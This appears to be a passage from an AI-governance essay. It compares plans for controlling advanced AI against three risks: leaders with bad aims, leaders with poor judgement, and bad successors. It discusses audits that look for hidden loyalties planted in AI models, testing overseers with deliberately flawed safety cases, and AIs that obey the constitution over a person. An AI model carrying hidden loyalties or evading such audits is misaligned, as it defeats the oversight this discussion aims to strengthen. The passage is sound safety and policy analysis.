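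But the criticism holds for judgement, because a lie detector can show that a regulator sincerely believes a safety case, but not that the regulator is right. The critic wants officials to promise publicly, before a crisis, to tell the truth, take responsibility and repair the harm they cause. Most officials already swear some kind of oath, so another promise probably wouldn't change much. It would be more useful to test regulators the way Plan A tests AIs, by occasionally slipping them a deliberately flawed safety case to see whether they reject it.

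### Bad aims, bad judgement and bad successors

A controller with bad aims wants power for himself or wants to harm people. One with good aims but poor judgement might approve an unsafe handoff or impose a well-meant policy that can't be undone. Audits for secret loyalties help against bad aims but not against poor judgement, because a well-meaning controller has nothing to hide and mainly needs people who will argue with him.

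Even a wise and decent controller will eventually leave, and a would-be autocrat could later inherit whatever powers earlier leaders had taken for good reasons. If each presidential election had a 5 percent chance of producing a would-be autocrat, the chance of getting at least one over ten elections would be about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10).

| Plans | Bad aims | Good aims, poor judgement | A good controller later replaced |
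|---|---|---|---|
| International agreement | Rivals and the public can see what he is doing, but may not be able to stop him at home | Outsiders can point out mistakes, though both governments may make the same one | The successor can withdraw from the deal, but doesn't start with a monopoly |
| One careful leader | Nobody may be able to stop him | One mistake may decide everything | The successor inherits the whole lead |
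| Deterrence | Foreign rivals may stop him from dominating them, but won't protect his own citizens | He may attack a harmless project or ignore a real warning | The successor may not respect the same red lines |
| Resilience | Independent institutions can resist, unless they all depend on AI he controls | Most mistakes stay local and people can correct them | Works as long as the institutions stay independent |

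A global halt avoids one risk of Plan A, because a bad leader would have no superintelligence to command. The halt's inspectors and its power to punish countries would still need supervision, and somebody would have to decide who controlled AI afterward.

Plans that rely on a careful leader do worst on this question, and careful companies can't fix this by choosing good people, since their boards or governments may replace those people later. Greenblatt and Larsen raise the possibility of Plan C's AIs obeying a political institution instead of the company. That would help only if the institution had real power over the AIs before the company handed control to them.

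### What would make the assumption safer

Several facts about institutions would make it easier to trust whoever is in charge:

- By law, military and police AIs obey the constitution instead of a particular person, and they refuse illegal orders in realistic tests.
- The armed forces buy AI from several companies, and no single company or official can change all of it at once.
- Congress, the courts and opposition parties can use AI about as capable as the president's.
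- Outside auditors have full access to training, and usually find the hidden loyalties that other researchers plant to test them.
- People keep enough important jobs in the army and government for a mass refusal to matter.

Governments would need to establish most of these before they automate their armed forces, because a leader with loyal robots could ignore a new law.

Giving everyone equal access to AI may conflict with releasing it cautiously. The AI Futures Project and its critic agree on limiting the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they offer everyone else. But when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, it presumably had a stronger model than the public did. A company could reduce this conflict by giving auditors and other branches of government supervised access during the delay, and by not using the model for its own work until others could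 too.
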